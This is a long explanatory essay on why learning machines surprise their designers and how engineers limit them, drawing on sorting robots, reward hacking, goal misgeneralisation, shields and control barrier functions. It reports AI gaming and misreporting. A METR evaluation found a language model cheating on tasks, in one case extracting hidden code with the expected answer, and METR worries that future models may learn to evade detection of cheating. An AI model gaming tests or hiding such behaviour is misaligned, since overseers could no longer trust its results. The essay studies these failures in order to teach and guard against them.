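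When Christiano and colleagues collected people's comparisons of clips only at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, because those clips came from a policy that played very differently from the later one. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

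More recently, researchers have tried to replace the human judges with vision-language models, which take in images and text. In *RoboReward*, Lee and Wagenmaker (2026) tested a range of these models on recordings of real robots and found none that did well across all the tasks. They also trained their own reward model. When used to train a real robot, it gave better results than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model, but worse results than rewards provided by people.

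*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy that practised a nut-assembly task with a vision-language model as its only source of reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The vision-language model had often classified the task as complete before the nut was in place, and the policy learned to produce the situations that caused this error.

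A reward model can therefore be accurate on ordinary recordings and still be a poor guide for training. Suppose it wrongly accepts one failed placement in fifty. Random errors at that rate would add only a little noise. But if the errors all occur when the gripper hides the bin from the camera, a robot can learn to hide the bin every time, and the share of failed placements the model accepts can rise from 2% towards 100%. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines another problem, in which a vision-language model rewards the same robot movement differently when the instruction is paraphrased.

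### Eleven hours or 270

Exploits can also distort tests of a finished system. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task didn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

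| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It had detected more cheating with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, though it adds that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. METR had some basis in the task instructions for calling a strategy disallowed. A sorting robot usually has only a reward, so its designers must decide afterwards which methods they would have forbidden.

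### Telling the two apart

A suspiciously good result is a reason to investigate, because it may exploit the score or be a real improvement. Lehman and colleagues report an example of each. Robert Feldt evolved control software for a simulated system that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier, and almost perfect solutions appeared at once. They applied so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. Babak Hodjat's system solved a signal-routing problem with what seemed to be too few rules. His team expected to find a bug, but they tested every possible case and the solution was correct.

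Engineers can't test every possible pile of parcels, so they need other evidence, most obviously a measure that played no part in training. Google's researchers trained their robots on labels for single attempts but judged them in the offices by the weight of misplaced waste, which a robot couldn't reduce by re-placing a can that was already sorted. But weight is a proxy too, since a robot that moved heavy bottles and ignored every wrapper would do well on it. An independent measure also stops being independent once designers use it to guide the search. Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that jump, and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He switched to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and evolution produced a long pole with a heavy head. It scored almost ten times better than before without jumping,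 by falling over and swinging its foot into the air.

Inspecting the end state catches other exploits. Checking that the output contains the same numbers as the input would have exposed the empty list, and a second camera would probably have exposed the false grasp. However, the re-placing arm leaves every item it touches in the correct bin, so an inspector must also know where the items were at the start. A bad method can also produce a correct result. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of language models that work with images, describes a model that answers a question about a chart correctly but makes up the visual evidence for its answer.

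Checks for side effects cover other changes the method causes, such as crushed boxes, torn labels, worn gripper fingers or deleted files. They matter most when the task really is complete, as with the forced gripper. Even a real improvement needs them. Amazon's adjusted grips reduced missed picks but slightly increased the number of parcels lifted together. However, people can check only for effects they have thought of, which is difficult when they didn't expect the method itself. A machine can also exploit a limit on a side effect. When researchers capped the processor time that GenProg's programs could use, it produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

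Engineers can also change the conditions and see whether the method still works. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit that distinguished two signals perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory and on the particular chip he used. In another experiment, simulated animals seemed to learn which foods were poisonous, but they were just eating every second item, because the researchers had alternated food and poison. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem.

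This test can reject a real improvement or accept a method that only exploits the score. A real improvement may depend on local conditions, as a picking order learned from cartons might fail with loose bottles, while re-placement would work with almost any item in any warehouse. A policy may also fail in new conditions because it learned a different goal from the intended one, without exploiting any flaw in the reward.

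A learner may even come to behave differently when tested. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Some organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication, so a proportion of them passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

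METR has a similar worry about language models. If a future model shows far fewer signs of cheating and concealment, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says outside testers can't tell which before the model's release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

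## Can designers predict what a learning machine will do?

A common objection to these surprises, older than the electronic computer, is that a machine does only what somebody told it to do. If so, a designer who thinks hard enough should be able to foresee everything a sorting robot will do, whether it learns or not.

### "Whatever we know how to order"

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered a variant of her claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him often, mostly because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. For example, he might assume that two voltages were equal and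 forget the assumption by the time he ran the experiment.

The surprises Turing reported prove little on their own, since a more careful experimenter would have had fewer. His more general point was that people tend to assume, wrongly, that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. An engineer can know every line of a program without knowing what it will do, because somebody still has to work out the consequences.

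Turing also described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict new outputs by studying old ones. The program did not learn, and Turing could predict any output by running it. The difficulty came from having only its past outputs to study.

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it, yet can still predict its behaviour to some extent. The rules that determine how the machine will react, whatever happens to it, stay fixed. Learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, which was Turing's answer to the apparent paradox of a machine changing its own rules. He compared such a machine to the United States Constitution. The push-then-grasp arm, for example, uses a fixed formula to update its estimates after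 every action.

Lovelace was right that everything the arm does follows from its instructions and from what happens on the table. But she also limited machines to what we "know how to order", and learning machines exceed that limit because their designers can cause a result without knowing what it will be. Melanie Mitchell, for example, knew how to order the search through which her simulated robot learned to leave a trail of cans, but she did not know how to order the trail itself.

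### Choosing what does the choosing

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked a similar question in the title of a 1952 article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* He answered that it can if it is able to use information from its own experience. The finished player's design then comes partly from its designer and partly from the games it has played.

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, explained how a machine could surpass its designer. He treated solving a problem as selecting an answer from a set of possibilities, and he measured the selection in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. Suppose a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to telephone Green, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits, so the secretary does most of the selecting.

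Mitchell's search had the same two stages, but they differed far more. Each of the 243 entries in her robot's table could hold any of seven actions, so there were 7²⁴³ possible tables, a number with 206 digits. Mitchell chose a scoring rule and a way of making changes, and never needed to examine the tables one by one.

Ashby had built a machine, the Homeostat, that worked this way. It had four boxes of components, each with a needle, and the boxes acted on one another. Whenever the needles would not settle at their central positions, the machine tried other combinations of internal settings until they did. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, without foreseeing in detail which would work.

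The argument counters the claim that a machine can select only what its designer has already selected. The machine is still not independent of its designer, because Ashby decided that the needles should settle in the centre.

### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that unforeseen behaviour was also dangerous. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations. His main example was a checkers program that scored possible moves by factors such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces could move. The program analysed past games and changed the weight of each factor to fit the games it had won. After some hours of this, it could beat its programmer, often with tactics nobody had foreseen.

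Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known program of this kind, disagreed. In a reply published that September, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes him as writing that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". The first four words of that quotation are missing from the long extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*.

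Yet Samuel had reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine play, his program learned to play a better game than he could. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, an incomplete list of factors that might matter, and a method for finding their weights. The program had to work out how much each factor mattered and whether it helped or hurt. His slogan is true only if "put in" covers everything that follows from the program and the games it plays, including results he could not have named.

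Samuel and Wiener were mostly answering different questions. Samuel was right about where his program's aims came from, and Wiener was right that Samuel could not foresee its tactics. But Wiener also concluded that the makers of such programs lack fully effective control over them. That conclusion needs further argument, because Samuel could switch his computer off whenever he liked.

Wiener also argued that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has done it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory need not be especially fast for this to happen.

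The same could happen with a parcel arm that makes one pick every 3 seconds, or 28,800 a day. An attendant who sees it crush a box can stop it at once. But if an unforeseen grip cracks the contents of one parcel in 5,000 and customers take two weeks to complain, the arm will have damaged about 80 parcels before the first complaint arrives.

Samuel remained unconvinced. In later comments on Wiener's work, he praised the paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery* as level-headed but also wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

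### Sorting by rules that never mention a pile

A machine can surprise its designers without learning anything. In *The Dynamics of Collective Sorting* (1991), Deneubourg and colleagues simulated simple robots that wandered at random among scattered objects of two kinds. Each robot remembered only what it had met recently. If f is the fraction of recent steps on which it met objects of a given kind, then

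probability of picking one up = (k₁ / (k₁ + f))²

probability of putting one down = (f / (k₂ + f))²

where k₁ and k₂ are constants. With k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.3, a robot that has met few objects of one kind (f = 0.02) picks up the next one it finds 69% of the time, and if it is already carrying one it puts it down only 0.4% of the time. Where such objects are common (f = 0.5), it picks one up 3% of the time and puts one down 39% of the time. Isolated objects therefore tend to move and grouped objects tend to stay, and after many steps each kind has gathered into clusters of its own. The formulas contain no cluster, and the robots neither communicate nor plan.

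Holland and Melhuish (1999) got a similar result with real robots in *Stigmergy, Self-Organization, and Sorting in Collective Robotics*. Their robots pushed two kinds of frisbee around an arena and let go when they bumped into another frisbee. With one kind, the robot dragged the frisbee back a short distance before letting go. This small difference was enough to produce a core of one kind surrounded by the other.

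The sorting no longer seems mysterious once you understand the mechanism, but even an engineer who knows the rules can't predict where the clusters will form. It also isn't always obvious what a rule will achieve in ordinary use, as Amazon's engineers learned from the rule that put uncovered parcels first.

### How much surprise an engineer can accept

Ronald and Sipper (2001) tried to define this kind of surprise in *Surprise versus unsurprise*. They call a system emergent when its designer describes it in terms of small local interactions, an observer describes its overall behaviour, and the link between the two is not obvious to the observer, even though the observer knows the design. Because people are easily surprised, Ronald and Sipper also ask how much effort it takes to see the link. By that standard, a neural network with millions of weights is far more surprising than the clustering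 robots, which are a mild case.

The paper gives two imaginary examples. In the first, an engineer installs a mail cart that follows lines painted on an office floor, and everyone expects it to do exactly what the layout implies. In the second, the same engineer evolves a robot to clear rubbish at night. In tests, it removes 72% of the items it finds, which pleases the client, but the engineer can only partly explain its odd routes. To make it work in a different building, the engineer would have to evolve it again.

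Ronald and Sipper call the cleaning robot's behaviour an "unsurprising surprise". The engineer expects the robot to work within known limits, though nobody fully understands how it does so. They contrast this with being utterly taken aback, which a company should try to prevent before selling a product. They mention handwriting recognisers that developed unexpected weaknesses after going on sale.

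They recommend much stricter testing for emergent products, because there is no well-understood theory for predicting where those products will stop working. The advice is sound, but they distinguish too sharply between conventional and emergent engineering. The five-line parcel program is entirely conventional, yet it also has to handle piles its author never thought of, so it needs testing too, although an engineer who finds a fault in it can at least see which line to change.

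### Four things to predict

The imaginary engineer could predict how much rubbish the robot would collect but not the route it would take. People who call a learning machine unpredictable may mean that they cannot predict its next action, its whole procedure, its outcome or its failure rate, and some of these are much harder to predict than others.

The next action is often the easiest thing to predict about a frozen policy. A designer who has the policy and the current camera picture can calculate the action, or the probability of each possible action if the policy chooses partly at random. However, this prediction comes only a moment before the action and doesn't explain it.

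The whole procedure is harder to predict because it depends on how the objects respond. Suppose, for example, that the push-then-grasp arm has finished learning and must handle 100 items, each touching its neighbours. A push frees an item 80% of the time, and a grasp of a freed item succeeds 95% of the time.

| Prediction for 100 items | Best forecast | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Push | Certain |
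| Whole procedure | Push, grasp, push, grasp, with no failures | Right about once in a trillion attempts |
| Outcome | All 100 items in hand within ten minutes | Almost certain |
| Failure rate | About 30 failed movements | Between 18 and 42 about 95% of the time |

The exact sequence of movements is almost impossible to predict, because every movement must turn out as forecast, and the chance of that is 0.76¹⁰⁰, or about one in a trillion. The total time is much easier to predict, because items that take longer than average are partly offset by items that take less. It averages 503 seconds and usually falls within 22 seconds of that.

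These forecasts assume that the designer knows the probabilities. With a real robot, someone has to measure them, and the designer can't tell which picks will fail from an average failure rate, even a precise one. Amazon measured its fleet's average failure rate very precisely, but its model's predictions of which of two picks would fail were often wrong.

### Expecting to lose at chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argued in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that people can sometimes predict an outcome because they expect intelligent behaviour. Suppose an amateur plays chess against Garry Kasparov, then one of the strongest players in the world. If the amateur could foresee every move Kasparov would make, he could play just as well himself. He can't play that well, so he can't foresee every move, but he can still be confident that Kasparov will win.

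Yudkowsky tests whether the amateur's forecasts of single moves could explain his forecast that Kasparov will win. The amateur writes down how likely he thinks each of Kasparov's possible moves is, and a machine then picks moves at random with those probabilities. His forecasts of single moves fit the machine at least as well as they fit Kasparov, yet the machine would play badly. His forecast of a win must therefore also rest on the belief that Kasparov's moves are good ones for winning.

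The first step applies less well to designers than to opponents, because a designer with a copy of a chess program can find out its next move by running it, without becoming a better player. But running the program doesn't let the designer foresee what it will do in games that haven't been played yet, and there the designer is in much the same position as the amateur.

The argument also depends on knowing the player's goal. In chess, the rules set that goal. If Kasparov had secretly decided to lose, his skill would make the forecast less accurate, because he would use it to lose. A trained robot's designers know which reward they chose, but they have to infer what goal the robot will pursue in new conditions.

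### The coin at the end of the level

An experiment from 2022 shows how that inference can fail. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. Touching the coin earns the only reward and ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. The researchers then tested the trained network on levels where the coin could be anywhere.

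The player still jumped over obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "reach the far right" had required the same actions and earned the same reward, so no one could have told from the player's scores which goal it had learned. A forecaster who assumed it had learned to get the coin would have been confident and wrong, while one who guessed that it had learned to reach the far right would have predicted most of its behaviour, including its success in getting past the obstacles.

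Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The system still acts competently in new conditions, but it pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. This differs from reward hacking because the reward was accurate. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in a small percentage of the training levels, the failure became less common. That remedy takes little effort, but it works only if designers think to vary the coin's position.

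Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe another case in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals*. A simulated player had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the player followed it anyway and kept collecting penalties.

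A sorting robot could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the can bin is always on the left during training. The robot then earns the same reward whether it learns to put cans in the can bin or in the left bin. If it learns the second rule and someone later swaps the bins, it will misplace every can it picks up, and a robot that is better at picking up cans will misplace more of them.

### What Rice's theorem leaves open

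Designers might try to prove what a policy will do by analysing its program, rather than guess its goal. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that such analysis has a limit. No general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No method can tell, for every control program, whether a robot will ever misplace a parcel. If such a method existed, it could also tell whether any given program P ever finishes. A designer could write a control program that runs P with the arm standing still and then, if P finishes, puts a parcel in the wrong place. The robot would misplace a parcel only if P finishes, so the method would answer both questions. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide whether every program finishes.

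The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, including ones that run forever. It doesn't prevent anyone from analysing a particular program, and a frozen policy is usually well suited to analysis. A typical network does a fixed number of calculations for each picture and then stops. The camera can produce only finitely many pictures, and designers can limit the number of movements in an episode. So a finite calculation can answer a question such as "does this policy ever select a movement longer than 20 centimetres?"

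The obstacle is the size of the calculation. Even a 64-by-64-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, a number with nearly 10,000 digits. Verification software avoids checking them one at a time by reasoning about whole ranges of inputs. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues used this approach to prove properties of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 artificial neurons. Networks that work from camera images are far larger. Amazon's model for scoring picks should be easier to analyse than an image-based policy because it uses a short list of measurements. Engineers could try to prove, for example, that its score never falls when one more suction cup touches the parcel and nothing else changes.

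A mathematical proof about a robot's neural network covers only what the network calculates. To prove that the arm never drops a bag, engineers would also need an accurate mathematical description of how bags slip. They would have to repeat the proof whenever the policy changed, which happens all the time if the policy keeps learning while it works.

### Thirty thousand clean picks

Where proof is out of reach, designers can measure how often a policy fails. Suppose a robot makes n picks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the picks are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

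(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a robot makes n picks without a failure, p, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails at most once in 10,000 picks, engineers therefore need about 30,000 picks without a failure. At one pick every 3 seconds, this takes 25 hours.

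If one pick fails, the test can continue, but the bound becomes about 4.74/n, so the engineers need about 47,400 picks in total, which takes nearly 40 hours. The test is also hard to pass. A robot that fails on average once in 10,000 picks has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail only about once in 285,000 picks.

The picks must also be independent, and on a real belt they often aren't. Suppose the engineers test 300 piles of 100 parcels, and failures depend mainly on the pile. The test is then closer to 300 independent trials than to 30,000, and the bound is nearer to 1 in 100. Repeating the test with the same 100 parcels adds even less information, because it mostly measures how well the arm handles those parcels.

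A change in the items can make the bound worthless even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the arm drops one kind of slippery bag 5% of the time and never fails with anything else. If these bags make up 0.1% of the parcels, the arm fails once in 20,000 picks and may well pass the test. If a new customer raises their share to 10%, the arm fails once in 200 picks. Google's waste sorters had a similar setback when the offices became busier.

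Each new policy also needs its own test. Google's engineers replaced their robots' policy about once a week, so a 25-hour test of each version would have been possible, though it would have taken a lot of robot time. But if a robot updates its policy after every pick, no version makes enough picks to test. Earlier results may still be useful evidence if the changes are small, but the 3/n formula doesn't account for them.

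### Forecasting failures since 2025

Few robotics laboratories can run 30,000 trials, and many compare policies on 10 to 50. Researchers need about 430 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 95%. If they check the results after a few trials and run more whenever the difference isn't yet convincing, each extra check raises the risk of a false result.

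*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that lets researchers check results as they come in and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without raising the overall risk of a false conclusion above the level they set at the start. The method needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier alternatives, but it measures a policy only in known conditions and doesn't show how the policy will perform in others.

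Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, forecast how well a robot would perform in new conditions. They used image-editing software to change its recorded camera pictures, for instance by altering the lighting or adding distracting objects, and estimated its success rate from how unusual the edited pictures were for the robot's policy. They checked the estimates against more than 500 real trials in twelve altered conditions. On average, the predicted and actual success rates differed by slightly less than 19 percentage points. Engineers can use such a forecast to judge that a change of lighting probably matters more than a new tablecloth, but if the predicted success rate is 70%, the real rate could easily be 50% or 90%.

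Simulation gives another kind of forecast, but its errors can be much larger, as they were for the drawer policy of Yin and colleagues.

Other researchers try to predict a failure while the robot is still working. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu, Ju and colleagues trained a small network on the internal signals of vision-language-action models from successful and failed attempts. The network estimates at each moment how likely the current attempt is to fail, and its estimates were useful even on tasks that were not in its training data.

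The researchers set the alarm level with a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. To limit false alarms to about 5% of successful attempts, they set the level so that about 95% of the recorded successes stay below it. The guarantee covers false alarms, not missed failures, and holds only while new attempts resemble the recorded ones. A robot that has learned the wrong goal may give no warning, since it can carry a can to the wrong bin smoothly and with high confidence.

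## How can behaviour be limited when it cannot be predicted?

Engineers can limit a robot's behaviour without predicting it, because a limit can apply to every action the policy might choose. For example, if software rejects every hand position outside a certain box, the hand stays in the box whether the policy is excellent, faulty or untrained.

### A box, a map and seven newtons

Google's waste sorters needed such limits because they practised on real bins, at first with policies that mostly failed. Herzog and colleagues confined the robot's hand to a box that covered the waste trays and the space above them. If a candidate movement ended outside the box, the software moved its endpoint back to the boundary before the network rated it. The gripper could not point upwards, and the base had to stay within a rectangle in front of the bins.

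Keeping the hand's targets inside a box keeps the hand away from someone standing beside the bins. The hand also stays inside the box between targets, because it moves in a straight line, and a straight line between two points in a box never leaves it. But the limit doesn't apply to the elbow, and it doesn't prevent accidents inside the box, such as knocking over a half-full cup.

A separate controller stopped each movement before the robot's elbow, or any other part except the fingers, hit an obstacle on a three-dimensional map built from the robot's depth sensors. The fingers were exempt because they have to touch things, so they could still poke a hole in a paper cup. The map can also miss glass and clear plastic, which depth sensors often have trouble detecting, or a person who reaches into a tray after the latest map update.

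The robot also stopped moving when the force at its wrist exceeded 7 newtons, about the weight of a 700-gram object. This limit catches collisions that the map has missed, but only after contact. It doesn't detect squeezing, because the two fingers press on an object from opposite sides and their forces cancel out at the wrist. The gripper could therefore crush a yogurt pot without triggering the limit.

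Within these limits, the robots still learned new behaviour, such as regrasping objects inside the box. The engineers did not have to foresee regrasping to make it reasonably safe.

### Planning ahead with a shield

The box checks one position at a time, but some accidents become unavoidable well before they happen. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe a way to plan ahead with a *shield*, a separate program that blocks or corrects any action that could lead to a breach of a stated safety condition. Engineers build one as follows:

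1. They write the safety condition in a formal language that can express statements about time, such as "always" and "in the next step".
2. They write a rough model of the environment, which gives every outcome that each action might have.
3. A computer treats the problem as a game. The robot chooses actions, and the environment acts as an opponent that may choose the worst outcome the model allows. The computer finds every state from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely.
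4. While the robot works, the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are among those safe states.

The paper's example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and up to 1 litre a second may flow out at any time. To reduce wear, the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Once the valve opens, the tank may therefore gain 6 litres before the valve can close again. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though a tank with 94 litres would not overflow in the next second. The computer worked out the 93-litre limit from the rules in less than a second, without anyone writing it into the program.

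Engineers can place the shield before the policy, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. A shield placed after the policy also works with a policy that has already finished learning. During training, however, engineers have to decide how to reward an action that the shield replaced. If the unsafe action receives the reward for its safe replacement, the policy may keep choosing the unsafe action. If the unsafe action receives a penalty instead, the policy will probably learn to avoid it. In both cases the shield must stay on after training, even if the robot has never crashed, because the shield may be what prevented the crashes.

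Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation. A car that learned to drive around a block without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In a submarine video game, the shield made the player surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing how well the player learned to score. In one maze-like world, though, the robot found the best route only when it could give the shield a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones.

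Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks no more than it has to, given the model. If the model overestimates the risk, the shield blocks useful actions, and if the model underestimates it, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a faulty valve lets in 3 litres a second. The tank could then gain 9 litres in three seconds, so opening the valve at 93 litres, which the shield permits, could make the tank overflow.

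Sometimes no action is completely safe. On slippery ground beside a pit of lava, almost any step might end in the lava, so a shield that allowed only actions certain to be safe could leave the robot unable to act. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes a shield once, before training, and lets engineers set a risk threshold. The tool can model the environment automatically because the environment is a small grid world whose rules are already in the software. For a pile of parcels, someone would have to write the model, including how half-empty bags might slip.

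### Slowing down near a wall

The shields in these examples work with separate states and time steps, whereas an arm moves continuously. For continuous movement, engineers often use a *control barrier function*, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain in detail. The engineers choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive in every safe state x and negative in every unsafe one. In its simplest form, the rule is

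dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The state may move towards the edge of the safe region, but it must do so more slowly the closer it gets.

Suppose an arm is moving straight towards a wall at speed v, and h is the distance between them. Then dh/dt is −v, so under the rule v may not exceed αh. With α at 2 per second and the wall 0.3 metres away, the arm may approach at up to 0.6 metres per second. At 0.1 metres, the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and at the wall it is zero. An arm that starts 0.3 metres away and always moves as fast as the rule allows will be about 4 centimetres from the wall after one second, and in theory will never reach it.

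Earlier versions of the method required that h never decrease, which would have kept the arm from approaching the wall at all. The newer rule leaves the policy much more freedom. At each moment, a small program finds the permitted movement closest to the policy's choice. If the policy outputs a speed of 0.9 metres per second towards the wall and 0.4 along it, the program reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.6 and leaves the other unchanged.

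The mathematical guarantee depends on accurate sensing. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 5 centimetres, the program still allows a speed of 0.1 metres per second when the arm is touching the wall. Engineers can add a safety margin by defining h so that it reaches zero some way in front of the wall. The rule also helps after a small error, because it requires the arm to move back towards the safe region when h is negative.

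The program also relies on a model of how the robot moves. If h measures the distance from the suction tool to the wall, a long parcel hanging from the tool will hit the wall before the tool does.

The arm must also be able to brake hard enough to follow the rule. At 0.6 metres per second, it must be able to slow by 1.2 metres per second every second. If it can slow by only 0.5, it needs 0.36 metres to stop and will hit a wall 0.3 metres away. To account for such limits, Ames and colleagues choose an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and define h as the smallest clearance the robot would have during it. Here h would be 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06 metres, so the state already counts as unsafe even though the arm hasn't touched anything.

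### An average of one cent

Engineers can also build limits into the training itself. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the robot receives a cost as well as a reward, and training looks for the policy with

the highest expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designers choose. A common method subtracts the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a weight, and raises the weight for as long as the average cost is above the limit.

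Because the limit applies to an average, it allows rare but very large harms. Suppose the designers set a limit of one cent of damage per pick. One policy scuffs every parcel slightly, at a cost of one cent each time. Another destroys a 1,000-dollar instrument once in every 100,000 picks and does no other damage. Both average one cent per pick. At a pick every 3 seconds around the clock, the second policy destroys an instrument about every three and a half days.

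Designers can limit the probability of any loss above 100 dollars, or the average loss in the worst 1% of picks. However, the robot needs a great many picks to learn about an event that happens once in 100,000 picks, and it may exceed the limit while it is still learning.

Even when training succeeds, nothing checks each action afterwards. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of SafeVLA, which uses constrained learning to make vision-language-action models safer. It argues that such methods treat safety as a soft objective and leave the robot dependent on how well its training carries over to new situations. The paper is promoting its own filter, but the criticism is fair. Engineers can use both methods, and constrained learning still has an advantage over filters, because a policy that has learned to keep away from obstacles needs fewer corrections.

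### Approved procedures or limited force

Some limits on behaviour would slow the push-then-grasp arm. Suppose the warehouse allows only procedures that an engineer has approved, and the only approved procedure is "grasp, and if that fails, grasp again". The arm's average time then rises from 5.03 to 6.00 seconds per item, and it handles 600 items an hour instead of 715.

Alternatively, the warehouse could allow any movement that keeps the contact force below a set limit. If an ordinary push stays below that limit, the arm keeps the whole gain, even if the engineer who set the limit never thought of pushing. But a limit set too low might force the arm to push more gently and free fewer items. Once a push works less than about 53% of the time, grasping directly is faster, and the arm is back to 6.00 seconds even though no one forbade pushing.

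One advantage of the list of approved procedures is that it also rules out harms that nobody has thought of. A gentle push might tip over an open bottle or move an item into the path of another machine. A force limit would permit both, but the list prevents them because it doesn't include pushing.

The choice therefore depends on how bad an unforeseen accident could be. Losing 115 items an hour is hard to justify if the worst outcome is a dented carton, but reasonable if the pile may contain medical samples. Engineers can also combine the approaches by letting the arm explore under a force limit in a test cell, studying the new procedures it finds, and approving the good ones for the warehouse. This delays the gain, and it works only if people can understand what the arm has found.

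### Approving one step at a time

An overseer could also judge each step during training instead of approving whole procedures. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a method based on this idea. Its name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions to increase

reward now + expected later rewards

whereas MONA chooses them to increase

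reward now + the overseer's approval.

The approval is a number for how useful the action seems to the overseer for the rest of the task. It mustn't depend on what happens afterwards. Later rewards no longer count towards earlier actions, so the learner has no incentive to set up a trick whose value the overseer can't see.

A sorting arm might learn to move a sorted item to a wrong bin so that it can earn a point by moving it back. If each pick is treated as a separate step, the move to the wrong bin earns nothing and an overseer would be unlikely to approve it, so the arm has no reason to learn this loop. An overseer who understands why pushing items helps can still approve it, so the arm can keep that faster procedure.

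Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three artificial environments. The one closest to a sorting robot was a small grid world with two blocks and a hole. The robot was supposed to push one block into the hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a block going in. When rewards could reinforce actions taken many steps earlier, the robot obstructed the camera's view with one block, then pushed both into the hole and collected the reward twice. With MONA it pushed in one block. When the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate, rewards had to reinforce actions from further back for the robot to do the task well. But even with very inaccurate judgements, they found a number of steps that let the robot do the task well without cheating.

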